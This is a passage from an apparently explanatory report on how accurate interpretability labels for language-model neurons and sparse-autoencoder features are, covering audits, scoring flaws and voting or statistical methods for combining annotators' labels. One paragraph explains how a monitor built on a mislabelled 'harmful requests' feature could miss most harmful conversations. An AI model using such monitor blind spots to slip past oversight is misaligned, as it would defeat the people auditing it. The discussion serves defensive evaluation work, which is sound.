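In the most direct comparison of human and automated labels, in 2024, Choi and colleagues asked four experts to label several randomly chosen neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then selected the expert whose labels consistently scored highest. This expert, one of the paper's authors, labelled 100 more neurons in six hours, or about 3.6 minutes each.

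The expert saw the same passages as the automated system but not its labels. The expert could score a draft label and improve it, and tried about three labels per neuron, while the automated system, based on GPT-4o mini, wrote 25. The researchers kept the highest-scoring label from each and tested it on new passages.

| Scoring model | Automated labels | Expert's labels | Neurons on which the automated label won |
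|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on automated labels | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Not trained for the task | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The first scoring model was trained on labels much like the automated ones, so it might have been biased towards their style. The second was not, and the automated labels still scored higher, though by less. The automated labels also benefited from more attempts, since the best of 25 labels will usually score higher than the best of three even if the writers are equally good. This difference in attempts matters less for a platform choosing between the two, because 25 labels from a model cost much less than 3.6 minutes of an expert's time.

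A difference in score may also mean little to a reader. For one neuron, the automated label was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by three examples, and it scored 0.83. The expert's label expressed the same idea, "Terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by seven examples, but scored 0.74. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a scoring model can learn patterns that make no sense to people and reward labels that are harder to understand.

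Most of the test passages were top activations and the rest were random text, so precision mattered little here too. The experiment shows that automated labels were slightly better at predicting where a neuron was active in those passages, but not whether the expert was better at excluding near misses. In Neuronpedia's game the year before, players had beaten GPT-4's labels about half the time. Newer models would probably do better against people than either of these, but researchers would need to repeat the contest with near misses and a current model to find out.

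### Assigned features and independent answers

In all of these experiments, researchers chose which features or images people would judge, whereas Neuronpedia's users choose for themselves. A biologist might label only features about biology and make far fewer mistakes than a crowd worker who has to judge whatever appears next. But users may also be drawn to pages where the label looks wrong, and the right label for those features is often the hardest to work out. Volunteers' error rate could therefore be higher or lower than the 23% found among paid workers.

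Users also see what others have written. The experts in Liu and colleagues' experiment could not see each other's ratings, and Choi and colleagues' expert could not see the automated labels. On a feature page, a visitor who has read the label "the word 'cat'" may not notice that every cat has a colour. Agreement is much weaker evidence when people have seen each other's answers. In the earlier calculation, three independent votes raised the probability that an image contained a lizard from 5% to 66%. If the second and third voters had copied the first, the three votes would count as one, and the probability would be only 15%.

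A platform could measure both effects with controls that Neuronpedia's game lacked. It could hide the existing labels from a random half of visitors and compare the two groups' accuracy. It could also ask some volunteers to label a few randomly assigned features as well as the ones they chose, which would show how much their accuracy depends on choosing their own features.

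## Audits of labels already published

An audit checks whether the labels researchers already use match the features they describe. Some audits have found false labels, and others have found labels that are true of so many features that they don't distinguish one from another.

### One label, many features

In May 2026, McCann reanalysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand for Sparse Feature Circuits, the project whose crowd workers had overlooked grammar. The features came from Gemma 2 2B and a much smaller model, Pythia 70M. (McCann's counts for the two models add up to 746 after removing one duplicate, and McCann doesn't explain the missing 24.) The researchers had used only 235 distinct labels, averaging 2.98 words. They had labelled 101 features "plural nouns", and 82.1% of features shared a label with at least one other.

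McCann calls this problem descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings. To measure it, McCann calculated how much uncertainty remains about which feature a label refers to:

H = Σ (nₐ / N) × log₂ nₐ

Here N is the number of features, nₐ is the number that share label a, and the sum runs over all the labels. The result is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

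Suppose four of eight features share the label "plural nouns", and the other four each have a label of their own. Someone guessing which feature a colleague has picked at random starts with log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of uncertainty. Once told the label, they have four candidates left, or 2 bits, if it is "plural nouns", which happens half the time. The other half of the time, the label identifies the feature, leaving 0 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as in a choice between two equally likely features.

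Reading a real label reduces the uncertainty about which feature is meant from 9.5 bits to an average of 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 7.2 features (2^2.85). The remaining uncertainty varies widely, since 129 features had a unique label, while the label "plural nouns" leaves 101 candidates.

The figure is specific to this collection, whose features were unusually likely to resemble one another because the project was studying grammar. McCann counted only identical wording, which understates the problem because "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. On the other hand, a reader who also knows a feature's layer has fewer features the label could refer to, because 60 of the 106 shared labels appear in more than one layer.

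Some of the lost detail was in the researchers' own notes. According to these notes, various "plural nouns" features activated in algebra, in scientific text or in any position in a sentence. For 39 of the 70 features with notes, a note included a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". A longer label could have included these differences. But two features can easily respond to the same thing, and then a longer label would not help. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out, an SAE has a fixed number of features and no limit on how similar they can be, so each may be interpretable without being clearly distinct from the others.

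McCann expected duplicates to be even more common among automated labels but did not test this. The only count available is at most weak evidence against it, because a small sample would contain few duplicates even if many features shared labels. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, the 113 features with automated labels had 111 different ones. If every label in an SAE with 262,144 features applied to exactly ten of them, a random 113 features would usually include no two with the same label.

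### Why agreement and label scores miss collisions

High agreement shows that annotators see the same pattern, even if their labels are too imprecise to tell features apart. For example, two annotators who independently wrote "plural nouns" for all 101 features would agree perfectly. Agreement may even favour collisions, because two people are more likely to both write "plural nouns" than "plural nouns in algebra". A platform that rewarded annotators for agreeing would therefore encourage them to leave out the details that make a label useful.

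Label scores have the same weakness, because the judge in a detection test never has to consider which other features the label would fit. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead. For each feature, the tester finds neighbours, which are other features that tend to activate on the same text. The tester then collects pairs of passages in which one passage activates only the original feature and the other activates only a neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge, given the label, rates the first passage as the better fit. A label that is equally true of both features would score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

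Using eight neighbours with four pairs each would cost roughly 32 times as much as a detection score. McCann's cheaper alternative is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. That would be easy to cheat, since adding a different meaningless word to each label would make them all unique. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a test closer to the first proposal, with up to 50 passages per feature where that feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active.

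### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Annotators can also agree on a pattern that disappears in text from another source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. An annotator who saw only one of these collections could have confidently written a label that did not fit the others.

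To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether each set contained top activations or a random selection. Some of the top activations were for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations of a neuron | 20 of 25 | 2 | 3 |
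| Top activations of a random direction | 27 of 33 | 6 | 0 |
| At random | 4 of 29 | 11 | 14 |

The annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so their agreement was not evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the pattern changes between collections. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

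Newer models have the same difficulty. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to split neurons' triggers into separate concepts and found averages of about 2.2 to 5.5 concepts per neuron, depending on the model and layer. The numbers depend on how finely the agents divide concepts, but a single label would often leave something out. Van der Ben and colleagues tested SAE features on four bodies of text and found that choices in the labelling and scoring procedure affected scores more than the type of SAE did.

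### The first audit of GPT-4's labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the label. The low precision and recall reported earlier came from these two checks.

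A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores were not more accurate. The correlation between the score and a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. All 300 had high scores, so this doesn't show that the scores were useless across the whole range, but it suggests that users gained little by choosing a label that scored 0.95 over one that scored 0.85.

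The labels were often worded in ways that made them hard to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". Another common wording was a general category followed by "specifically", as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues could not tell whether that label predicts that the neuron will activate on a question mark.

### How good the labels are now

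In the most direct recent check of Neuronpedia's labels, a small one, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from one SAE for layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. The top activations had no coherent pattern for 155 features. Of the other 45, 23 had accurate labels and 22 had inaccurate ones. Only 11.5% of the 200 features therefore had both a clear pattern and a correct label.

Better annotators could have corrected the 22 wrong labels, but probably not the other 155, because those features had no clear pattern. A volunteer assigned random features from this SAE would spend most of the time on features that have no good label.

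The result may not apply to other SAEs, or even to other layers of the same model. Meng and colleagues later used a language model to filter the labels in whole SAEs, and the sizes of their training and test sets show roughly how many passed. For layer 31, between about 14,000 and 26,000 of 262,144 features passed (5% to 10%), which is broadly consistent with the manual check. For layer 16, at least 50,000 passed (19%).

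Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found wrong labels on Neuronpedia while investigating their own model's apparent mistakes. They had trained the model to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. They examined 100 cases in which the model's description scored zero for similarity to Neuronpedia's label. They attributed 43.5% of these cases to errors in Neuronpedia's label and about 27% to errors by their model. Most of the rest involved very rare features or errors by the judge that scored similarity. In one case, the feature activated on phrases such as "rather than", but Neuronpedia's label described technical terms for computational processes.

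This is not an error rate for Neuronpedia, because it comes only from 100 cases where the two descriptions clashed, and the researchers had a reason to prefer their own. But the best version of the trained model also did better in a separate test on new features, with an average simulation score of 0.456 compared with 0.433 for the official labels, even though it had learned from labels like these and had not seen any of the features' activating passages.

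Neuronpedia's stored scores do not reliably show which labels are good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) audited the stored results of fuzzing, a test in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a label, for 500 GPT-2 features. The software that built the tests marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that should fit the label and 3.6 in passages that should not. A rule that ignored the label and counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, with both kinds of passage weighted equally, while the language models, which had the label, were right 83.8% of the time.

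The rule needed the number of marks in the non-fitting passages as an input. A version that worked out this number from the test itself scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Chen did not find that the language models were using the same clue, and removing it left the average score of the one tested unchanged. The labels were still informative. On ordinary passages without such clues, another model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. A score of 84% means little until someone has checked what a method that ignores the label would score.

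A high score also doesn't guarantee that a feature has one meaning. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) lists the ten features with the highest label scores in one SAE, and one of them is labeled "legal terminology, prostaglandins, sociodemographic factors".

Even a feature with a clear meaning may fail to activate on much of the text that its label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new passages resembling those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that activated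 it, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

One known cause is that an SAE may have both a "math" feature and an "algebra" feature. Because training penalises activity, the "math" feature may stay inactive on algebra, where only the "algebra" feature activates. The label "math" would then fit every passage in the top activations but mislead someone who used the feature to find mathematical text.

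### Why published features look clearer than most

People usually put a feature in a list or a paper because its meaning looks clear, so a reader who has seen only those features will overestimate how clear features are in general. Nobody appears to have compared Neuronpedia's public lists with random features, but Meng and colleagues' figures show how large the effect could be. In their random sample, 11.5% of features had a clear pattern and a correct label. Among only the features with a clear pattern, the share would have been 51%. Leaving out features with labels that looked wrong would have raised it to nearly 100%, with the same SAE and labels.

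Browsing features in numerical order can have a similar effect. Meng and colleagues found that good labels were more common among low-numbered features, probably because the training method for these SAEs prioritises the earliest features. A visitor who looks at the first 50 features will get too favourable an impression of the labels.

Researchers also select features before they calculate averages. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an interpretability score for 100 random features, but draws them from features that had already passed tests of how strongly and in how many contexts they activated. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, after removing those that were too rare or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own passages. They had good reasons for this and reported it, but their results describe only about a fifth of the original 10,000.

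To avoid bias in which features people see, an audit can rate a random sample and report how many features were left out. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors rated 30 random active features from each sparse autoencoder, looking for a pattern in all of the top 20 passages and in weaker activations. They still warned that raters could be overconfident and miss a feature's second meaning. Random sampling does not remove people's tendency to find a pattern in whatever they are shown.

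### What a wrong label costs

People who search by label text can get irrelevant features and miss relevant ones. The "rather than" feature would appear in a search for algorithms but not in one for contrasts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, only 11% to 13% of the features that separated good summaries from bad ones had labels that matched keywords for the quality being judged, so a keyword search would have missed most of them. The labels may still be correct, since a feature can track quality while responding to something else, such as numbers.

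Using labels to choose which features to steer is even riskier. Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's labels could identify the neurons that GPT-2 uses for a task such as naming a country's capital. They replaced the chosen neurons' values with those from a different sentence and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better, but choosing neurons by their measured activations was far more effective in every case. These were early labels for single neurons, and current labels for SAE features may do better. Still, measuring activations takes so little compute that there is little reason to rely on the label alone.

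The consequences could be worse in safety work. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature that appears to represent harmful requests. If it activated on only a fifth of them, a monitor that relied on it would miss the other four-fifths, and an auditor who saw no activity might wrongly conclude that a conversation was harmless. Checking the top activations would not reveal the problem, because they could all come from harmful requests.

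Circuit diagrams, which show how features combine to produce an output, often give only a short label for each feature. The label "plural nouns" could refer to any of the 101 features in McCann's collection, so another researcher would need the feature's number and layer to check it. For this reason, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, records the model, SAE and number of each feature it labels. It uses Neuronpedia's labels only to cross-check its own.

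A correct label can still lead readers to a wrong explanation. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) includes a diagram of the features that made a model more likely to write "guilty" in a sentence about a jury. One feature, which made a small contribution, was for "happy" and "happily", and a reader could easily invent a reason why happiness should matter to a verdict. One author checked separately whether each label was accurate and whether the feature supported the diagram's interpretation. The author did not count the "happy" feature as support because it gave little evidence of the legal meaning of "guilty".

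## Combining conflicting labels by votes and statistical models

A feature's page can show several labels, but a search result or a circuit diagram usually has room for only one. When annotators disagree, a platform needs a rule for choosing which label to show. The simplest rule is to count votes. Other rules give some annotators more weight, reward honest answers or require agreement between people who usually disagree. All these rules work best when many people judge the same item, but few features on Neuronpedia have had that many judges.

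### Majority vote

Suppose a feature has two candidate labels, one right and one wrong, and three annotators each have a 70% chance of choosing the right one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least two of them are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A majority vote of five such annotators would be right 83.7% of the time. But adding annotators makes the vote less accurate on hard features, where each annotator is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time and a vote of five 31.7%. The cat feature could easily be such a case if most people who look at its top activations settle for "the word 'cat'".

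In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) suggest, as a rough guide, combining labels only when annotators share little bias, the instructions are clear, and the task is more objective than subjective. Feature labels meet the last condition fairly well, because a feature either activates on a passage or doesn't. They fall short on the first, because everyone on a feature page looks at the same top activations. The instructions are also a problem, because voters may differ on whether "best" means most exact or easiest to use.

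The votes must be independent too. If the second and third annotators copy the first, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one person. If they each have a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise decide for themselves, at least one of them copies three times out of four. The first annotator's choice then has a majority whatever the other person thinks. Overall, the group is right 72.1% of the time, so three-quarters of the benefit of voting is lost.

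### The effect of seeing earlier votes

People can follow others without meaning to. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured the effect of one visible vote on a news site where users rated each other's comments. For five months, they randomly gave new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. Of 101,281 comments, 4,049 received the up-vote and 1,942 the down-vote, according to a press report reprinted by Observatório da Imprensa. The other 95,000 or so were the control group.

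MIT News reported that the first person to see a comment with an added up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it too, and that these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. An added down-vote led to some further down-votes, but other people corrected it with enough up-votes to cancel them out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes that at least part of the added up-vote's effect was a change of opinion, and reports little evidence that it drew in a different set of voters.

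*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) found a different pattern on Reddit. An added up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments, while an added down-vote lowered the scores of comments by 37%. One likely reason is that Reddit sorts comments by score, so a down-vote also makes a comment harder to find, whereas the site in the first experiment sorted comments only by time. If a platform sorted a feature's labels by votes, each vote would affect how easily people find a label, in addition to any effect on their opinion of it. Showing the labels in random order would remove the effect on visibility.

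Neither experiment used items with a right answer. On the first site, herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or IT. Feature labels are probably closer to IT, so earlier votes on them may influence later ones less than these averages suggest.

A displayed label may influence people more than a displayed vote. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to choose themes for 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines, with five people per quotation. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and others saw none. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the page presented the suggestions. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. A majority applied the theme "basing decisions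 on data" to four quotations without suggestions, and to 19 in a group that saw suggestions.

The second group would seem more reliable if judged only by agreement. The task had no answer key, so the experiment doesn't show whether the suggestions made the choices better or worse. Experts might also be harder to sway than crowd workers. But Neuronpedia's visitors are in much the same position as the second group, because nearly every feature already has an automated label when they arrive.

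Players of the 2023 labelling game noticed the problem within weeks. One asked whether seeing other people's answers straight away would cause confirmation bias. Another had started forming an opinion before looking at the existing label, and suggested hiding it until the player clicked. Lin was interested but explained that he showed the labels to prevent duplicates. If players couldn't see "banana", some would submit "bananas", which would clutter the page and divide the votes.

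A platform can avoid both problems by asking people for their own label before showing them any others. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels short texts in several languages, annotators record their own judgement before they see a language model's answer. On a feature page, a visitor could write a label, then see the others and say whether any of them means the same thing. This would give the platform an independent opinion and remove duplicates. However, it takes more effort than a single click, and some visitors would leave before finishing.

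### Split votes

Lin's worry about duplicates is a well-known weakness of giving each person one vote. Suppose twelve people vote, with four for "banana", three for "bananas" and five for "cherry". "Cherry" wins, although seven of the twelve think the feature is about bananas. Other ways of counting would reverse the result:

| Rule | "banana" | "bananas" | "cherry" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
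| One vote each | 4 | 3 | 5 | "cherry" |
| Merge duplicates first | 7 | merged | 5 | "banana" |
| Approval voting: vote for every label you accept | 7 | 7 | 5 | Tie between the banana labels |
| Ranked choice: drop the last label and transfer its votes | 7 | dropped | 5 | "banana" |

The last two rows assume that everyone who prefers one banana label also accepts the other. All three alternatives work here because the duplicate labels mean the same thing, but they give different results when labels only partly overlap in meaning.

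Merging labels requires deciding which ones are duplicates. Lin suggested having the server check each new label for similarity, perhaps with GPT-4, and count a near-duplicate as a vote for the existing label. He also recognized that a small change in wording can be a real improvement in meaning. If a careless check merged "cat with a color before it" into "the word 'cat'" because both contain "cat", players' votes for the better label would count towards the worse one.

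Braylan and colleagues measure the distance between every pair of answers instead of deciding whether two answers are duplicates. Their simplest rule is to choose the answer with the smallest average distance from the others. If "banana" and "bananas" are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.9 from "cherry", the average distances for the twelve votes are 0.44 for "banana", 0.45 for "bananas" and 0.57 for "cherry". "Banana" therefore wins without being merged with "bananas". But this rule favours typical answers, and a vague label is often close to all the others. With free text such as translations, the method also only selects from the existing answers. If each annotator has noticed a different part of the pattern, someone still has to write a label that covers all of it.

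Approval voting has a similar bias towards vagueness. Suppose ten people look at the cat feature and seven notice the colours. All ten might approve "the word 'cat'", because the word appears in every passage, while only those seven approve the longer label. The vaguer label wins by ten votes to seven. Under ranked choice, the seven would put the longer label first, and it would win in the first round.

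Ranked choice can also eliminate a label that most voters prefer to each of the others. Suppose five people rank "black cat" first, four rank "the word 'cat'" first, and three rank "cat with a color before it" first. If the first two groups both put the colour label second, ranked choice eliminates it because it has the fewest first choices. Yet it would beat "black cat" by seven votes to five and "the word 'cat'" by eight to four. Voters would pick it if they compared two labels at a time. Lin considered a game mode like this, "This Vs That", in which players would choose between two labels and could not skip.

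For a polysemantic feature, none of these rules should produce a single winner. If the feature responds to both bananas and cherries, the five people who voted for "cherry" and the other seven were all correct. Lin considered asking for combined labels such as "cat or tomato or purple", but pointed out that these become unwieldy with four or five meanings and that users could submit the same list in a different order. He thought the site would eventually need ranked choice or a way to vote for several labels. Approval voting suits this case best, because the site could display every label with enough approvals.

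### Weighting annotators by their reliability

Counting rules treat a specialist and a careless visitor alike. If a platform knew how reliable each person was, it could do better. Suppose one annotator, who is right 90% of the time, chooses the first of two labels, and two annotators, who are each right 60% of the time, choose the second. If both labels are equally likely at the start, the calculation is

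first label: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

second label: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The first label's probability is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so the platform should choose the lone annotator's label. It would take six annotators with 60% reliability to outweigh one with 90%.

The difficulty is that nobody knows these percentages, because features have no answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the same problem for patient records, where doctors made mistakes and the true answer was unavailable. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together:

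1. Take the majority's verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the provisional ones to estimate that annotator's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of definite answers, until the numbers stop changing.

An invented example shows how this can identify a good annotator whom the majority often overrules. Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge whether 100 labels fit their features. Half of the labels fit, and the counts below are those expected if Ana were right 90% of the time and Ben and Cleo were each right 60% of the time.

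| Who agreed | Labels | Majority's answer | Model's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | The shared answer | The shared answer (95% likely) |
| Ana and Ben | 24 | Ana and Ben's | Ana and Ben's (90%) |
| Ana and Cleo | 24 | Ana and Cleo's | Ana and Cleo's (90%) |
| Ben and Cleo | 18 | Ben and Cleo's | Ana's (80%) |

At first, Ana seems only slightly better than the others. She agrees with the majority on 82 labels, and Ben and Cleo on 76 each. On the 18 labels where both disagree with her, the first round gives her answer a probability of 31%. But Ben and Cleo agree with each other on only 52 labels, hardly more than chance, while each agrees with Ana on 58. As the steps are repeated, this pattern gradually shifts the estimates. The probability of Ana's answer on those 18 labels passes 50% in the sixth round and settles at 80%, with her reliability estimated at 90% and theirs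 at 60%. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". By the end, the model chooses Ana's answer on every label, and its expected accuracy is 90%, compared with 79% for the majority.

The full model also allows for annotators who lean towards a particular answer. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* with two possible answers, the first of which is correct for 20% of items. Two annotators give the first answer and one gives the second. But the first two annotators wrongly give the first answer to 40% and 30% of the items for which the second is correct. Once the model allows for this, the first answer has a probability of only 11%, despite its majority. By the same logic, a vote from someone who approves 90% of labels whether or not they fit has no effect on the result.

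Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowd workers' judgements about the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 workers per sentence. The model assigned most sentences a label with high confidence, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. The crowd's labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels.

The model goes wrong when annotators make the same mistakes, because it estimates their accuracy only from their agreement. Suppose Ben and Cleo are accounts belonging to one person and always vote the same way. They form the majority on every label, so the first round gives them perfect scores, and no later round corrects this. Two copies of one language model could have the same effect without anyone intending to cheat. Oikarinen and colleagues' ratings calculation, which assumed one error rate for all crowd workers, also assumed that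 their errors were independent.

Weighting workers by their estimated reliability can also give specialists too much influence outside their specialty. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item and some workers who are experts on only one of them. The model gives these workers most of the weight on both types and gets the other type wrong, while majority voting performs well. On Neuronpedia, someone who labels chemistry features well could overrule an Italian speaker on a feature about Italian prepositions. A platform could estimate reliability separately for each subject, but it would then have even fewer votes for each estimate.

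### Too few votes

We could see how reliable Ana was only because the same three people had judged the same 100 labels. During the labelling game's beta test, players cast about 500 votes on 3,000 labels, or one vote for every six labels. If the votes had fallen at random, about 37 labels would have had two or more votes, and only about two would have had three or more. The real votes may have clustered on popular neurons, which would have helped a little, but no statistical method can estimate the reliability of voters who have hardly any labels in common.

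The game also had no down-votes, although one player suggested them, so players could not record that a label was wrong. To estimate reliability, a platform would need to ask whether a label fits and store both yes and no answers.

This question would also limit the possible answers to two. The full Dawid–Skene model has a table for each annotator, with one entry for each combination of true answer and given answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the number of annotations the model needs therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of annotators times the square of the number of answers. With "fits" and "doesn't fit", each annotator's table has four entries. If the answers were the 235 distinct labels that McCann found for the features in Sparse Feature Circuits, each table would have 55,225. Also, labels such as "banana" and "cherry" are options for one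 feature but irrelevant to the next, so one table could not cover every feature.

Even with two answers, weighting needs several votes per item. Braylan and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted methods on 288 simulated datasets. In yes-or-no tasks where annotators varied widely in reliability, they measured these average accuracies:

| Annotators per item | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
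| Fewer than five | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Five or more | 92.2% | 94.3% |

With few annotators, reliability estimates are so rough that the weights can favour the wrong people. When most annotators were unreliable, weighting did slightly worse than a simple majority even with five or more annotators per item. A well-designed model reduces this risk by treating annotators as about equally reliable until there is enough evidence to separate them. On a feature with two votes, such a model would give almost the same answer as a majority vote, which cannot settle a disagreement between two people.

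One remedy is to include some items with known answers. Braylan and colleagues report that this helps most when each item has few annotators. Neuronpedia could occasionally show visitors a feature that researchers had already tested thoroughly, and use their answers to judge how reliable their other votes are. But someone who is right on 16 of 20 of these features could have a true reliability from about 58% to 92%. Twenty test questions are also a lot to ask of a volunteer who may cast only a few votes.

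### Rewarding honest answers when nobody knows the truth

All of these methods assume that people report what they believe. People have little reason to do otherwise on a site that doesn't reward votes. A platform that paid for votes, or gave points for them as the game did, would need some way to discourage careless and dishonest voting.

Rewarding annotators for agreeing with each other can discourage them from reporting bad labels. Suppose that 90% of a site's labels fit their features, and a careful check gives the right verdict 80% of the time. An annotator checks a label and finds that it doesn't fit. Because most labels fit, there is still a 69% chance that this one does, and a 62% chance that the next person will say so. The annotator would therefore expect to earn more by voting "fits", and the site would lose the evidence from the check.

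Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, removes this incentive. It turns each person's answer into a forecast of someone else's answer and pays them according to how accurate the forecast is. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) illustrates the idea with journal referees. If a paper is good, most referees should recommend it, so one referee's honest opinion helps predict another's.

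In the example, the site would convert a vote of "fits" into a forecast that the next checker has a 22% chance of voting "doesn't fit". It would convert a vote of "doesn't fit" into a forecast of 38%. Each person then earns

1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the next checker votes "doesn't fit" and 0 otherwise. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the forecast with the highest expected payment is the one that matches the true probability. The annotator who found a poor fit expects to earn 0.763 by admitting it and 0.735 by voting "fits". If everyone else is honest, honesty pays best.

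An annotator who expects everyone else to vote "fits" without reading anything earns the most by doing the same. If all the annotators do this, each earns 0.953, compared with an average of 0.813 when all are careful and honest. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, identify this as one of the original method's two main weaknesses. The other is that the organiser must know the starting probabilities, here the 90% and 80%. They designed a method that doesn't need these probabilities and pays honest people more than lazy ones. But they also proved that, for a large class of such methods, at least one scheme in which people agree to swap the meanings of their answers pays at least as much as honesty.

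The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score is

log (share of people who gave the answer / average share that people predicted)

using the geometric average. Suppose that 35% of annotators choose "cat with a color before it", when the average prediction was 20%, and the other 65% choose "the word 'cat'", when the average prediction was 80%. With natural logarithms, the first group scores 0.56 and the second −0.21. This seems well suited to feature labels, because people who notice a subtle pattern often know that others will miss it, whereas people who miss it have no reason to expect the longer answer.

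Prelec proved that, of all the stable patterns of behaviour, truth-telling gives people the highest expected score of this kind, according to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016). His result is for large groups, but *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that Witkowski and Parkes later designed versions for small ones. The extra question also doubles the work. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) describes resistance to collusion as a challenge even for methods that have more information.

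Honest annotators can also be wrong. If they all see only a feature's top activations and sincerely but mistakenly believe that it represents the word "cat", peer prediction and the truth serum both reward them for saying so. The same problem applies to language models, which may share a misconception because they learned from similar text. The two methods would help a platform that paid many strangers to judge the same labels, but Neuronpedia currently has little use for them because it has few votes and no payments.

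### Agreement between people who usually disagree

The social network X uses another kind of rule for Community Notes, the short corrections that its users write beneath misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* follows the same principle and requires agreement between people who have disagreed in past ratings. The system infers their points of view from the ratings alone, by fitting the formula

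predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The number μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The rater and the note each have a position on a line, fᵤ and fₙ, and the product of these positions is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The term iₙ is the note's remaining appeal after allowing for viewpoint.

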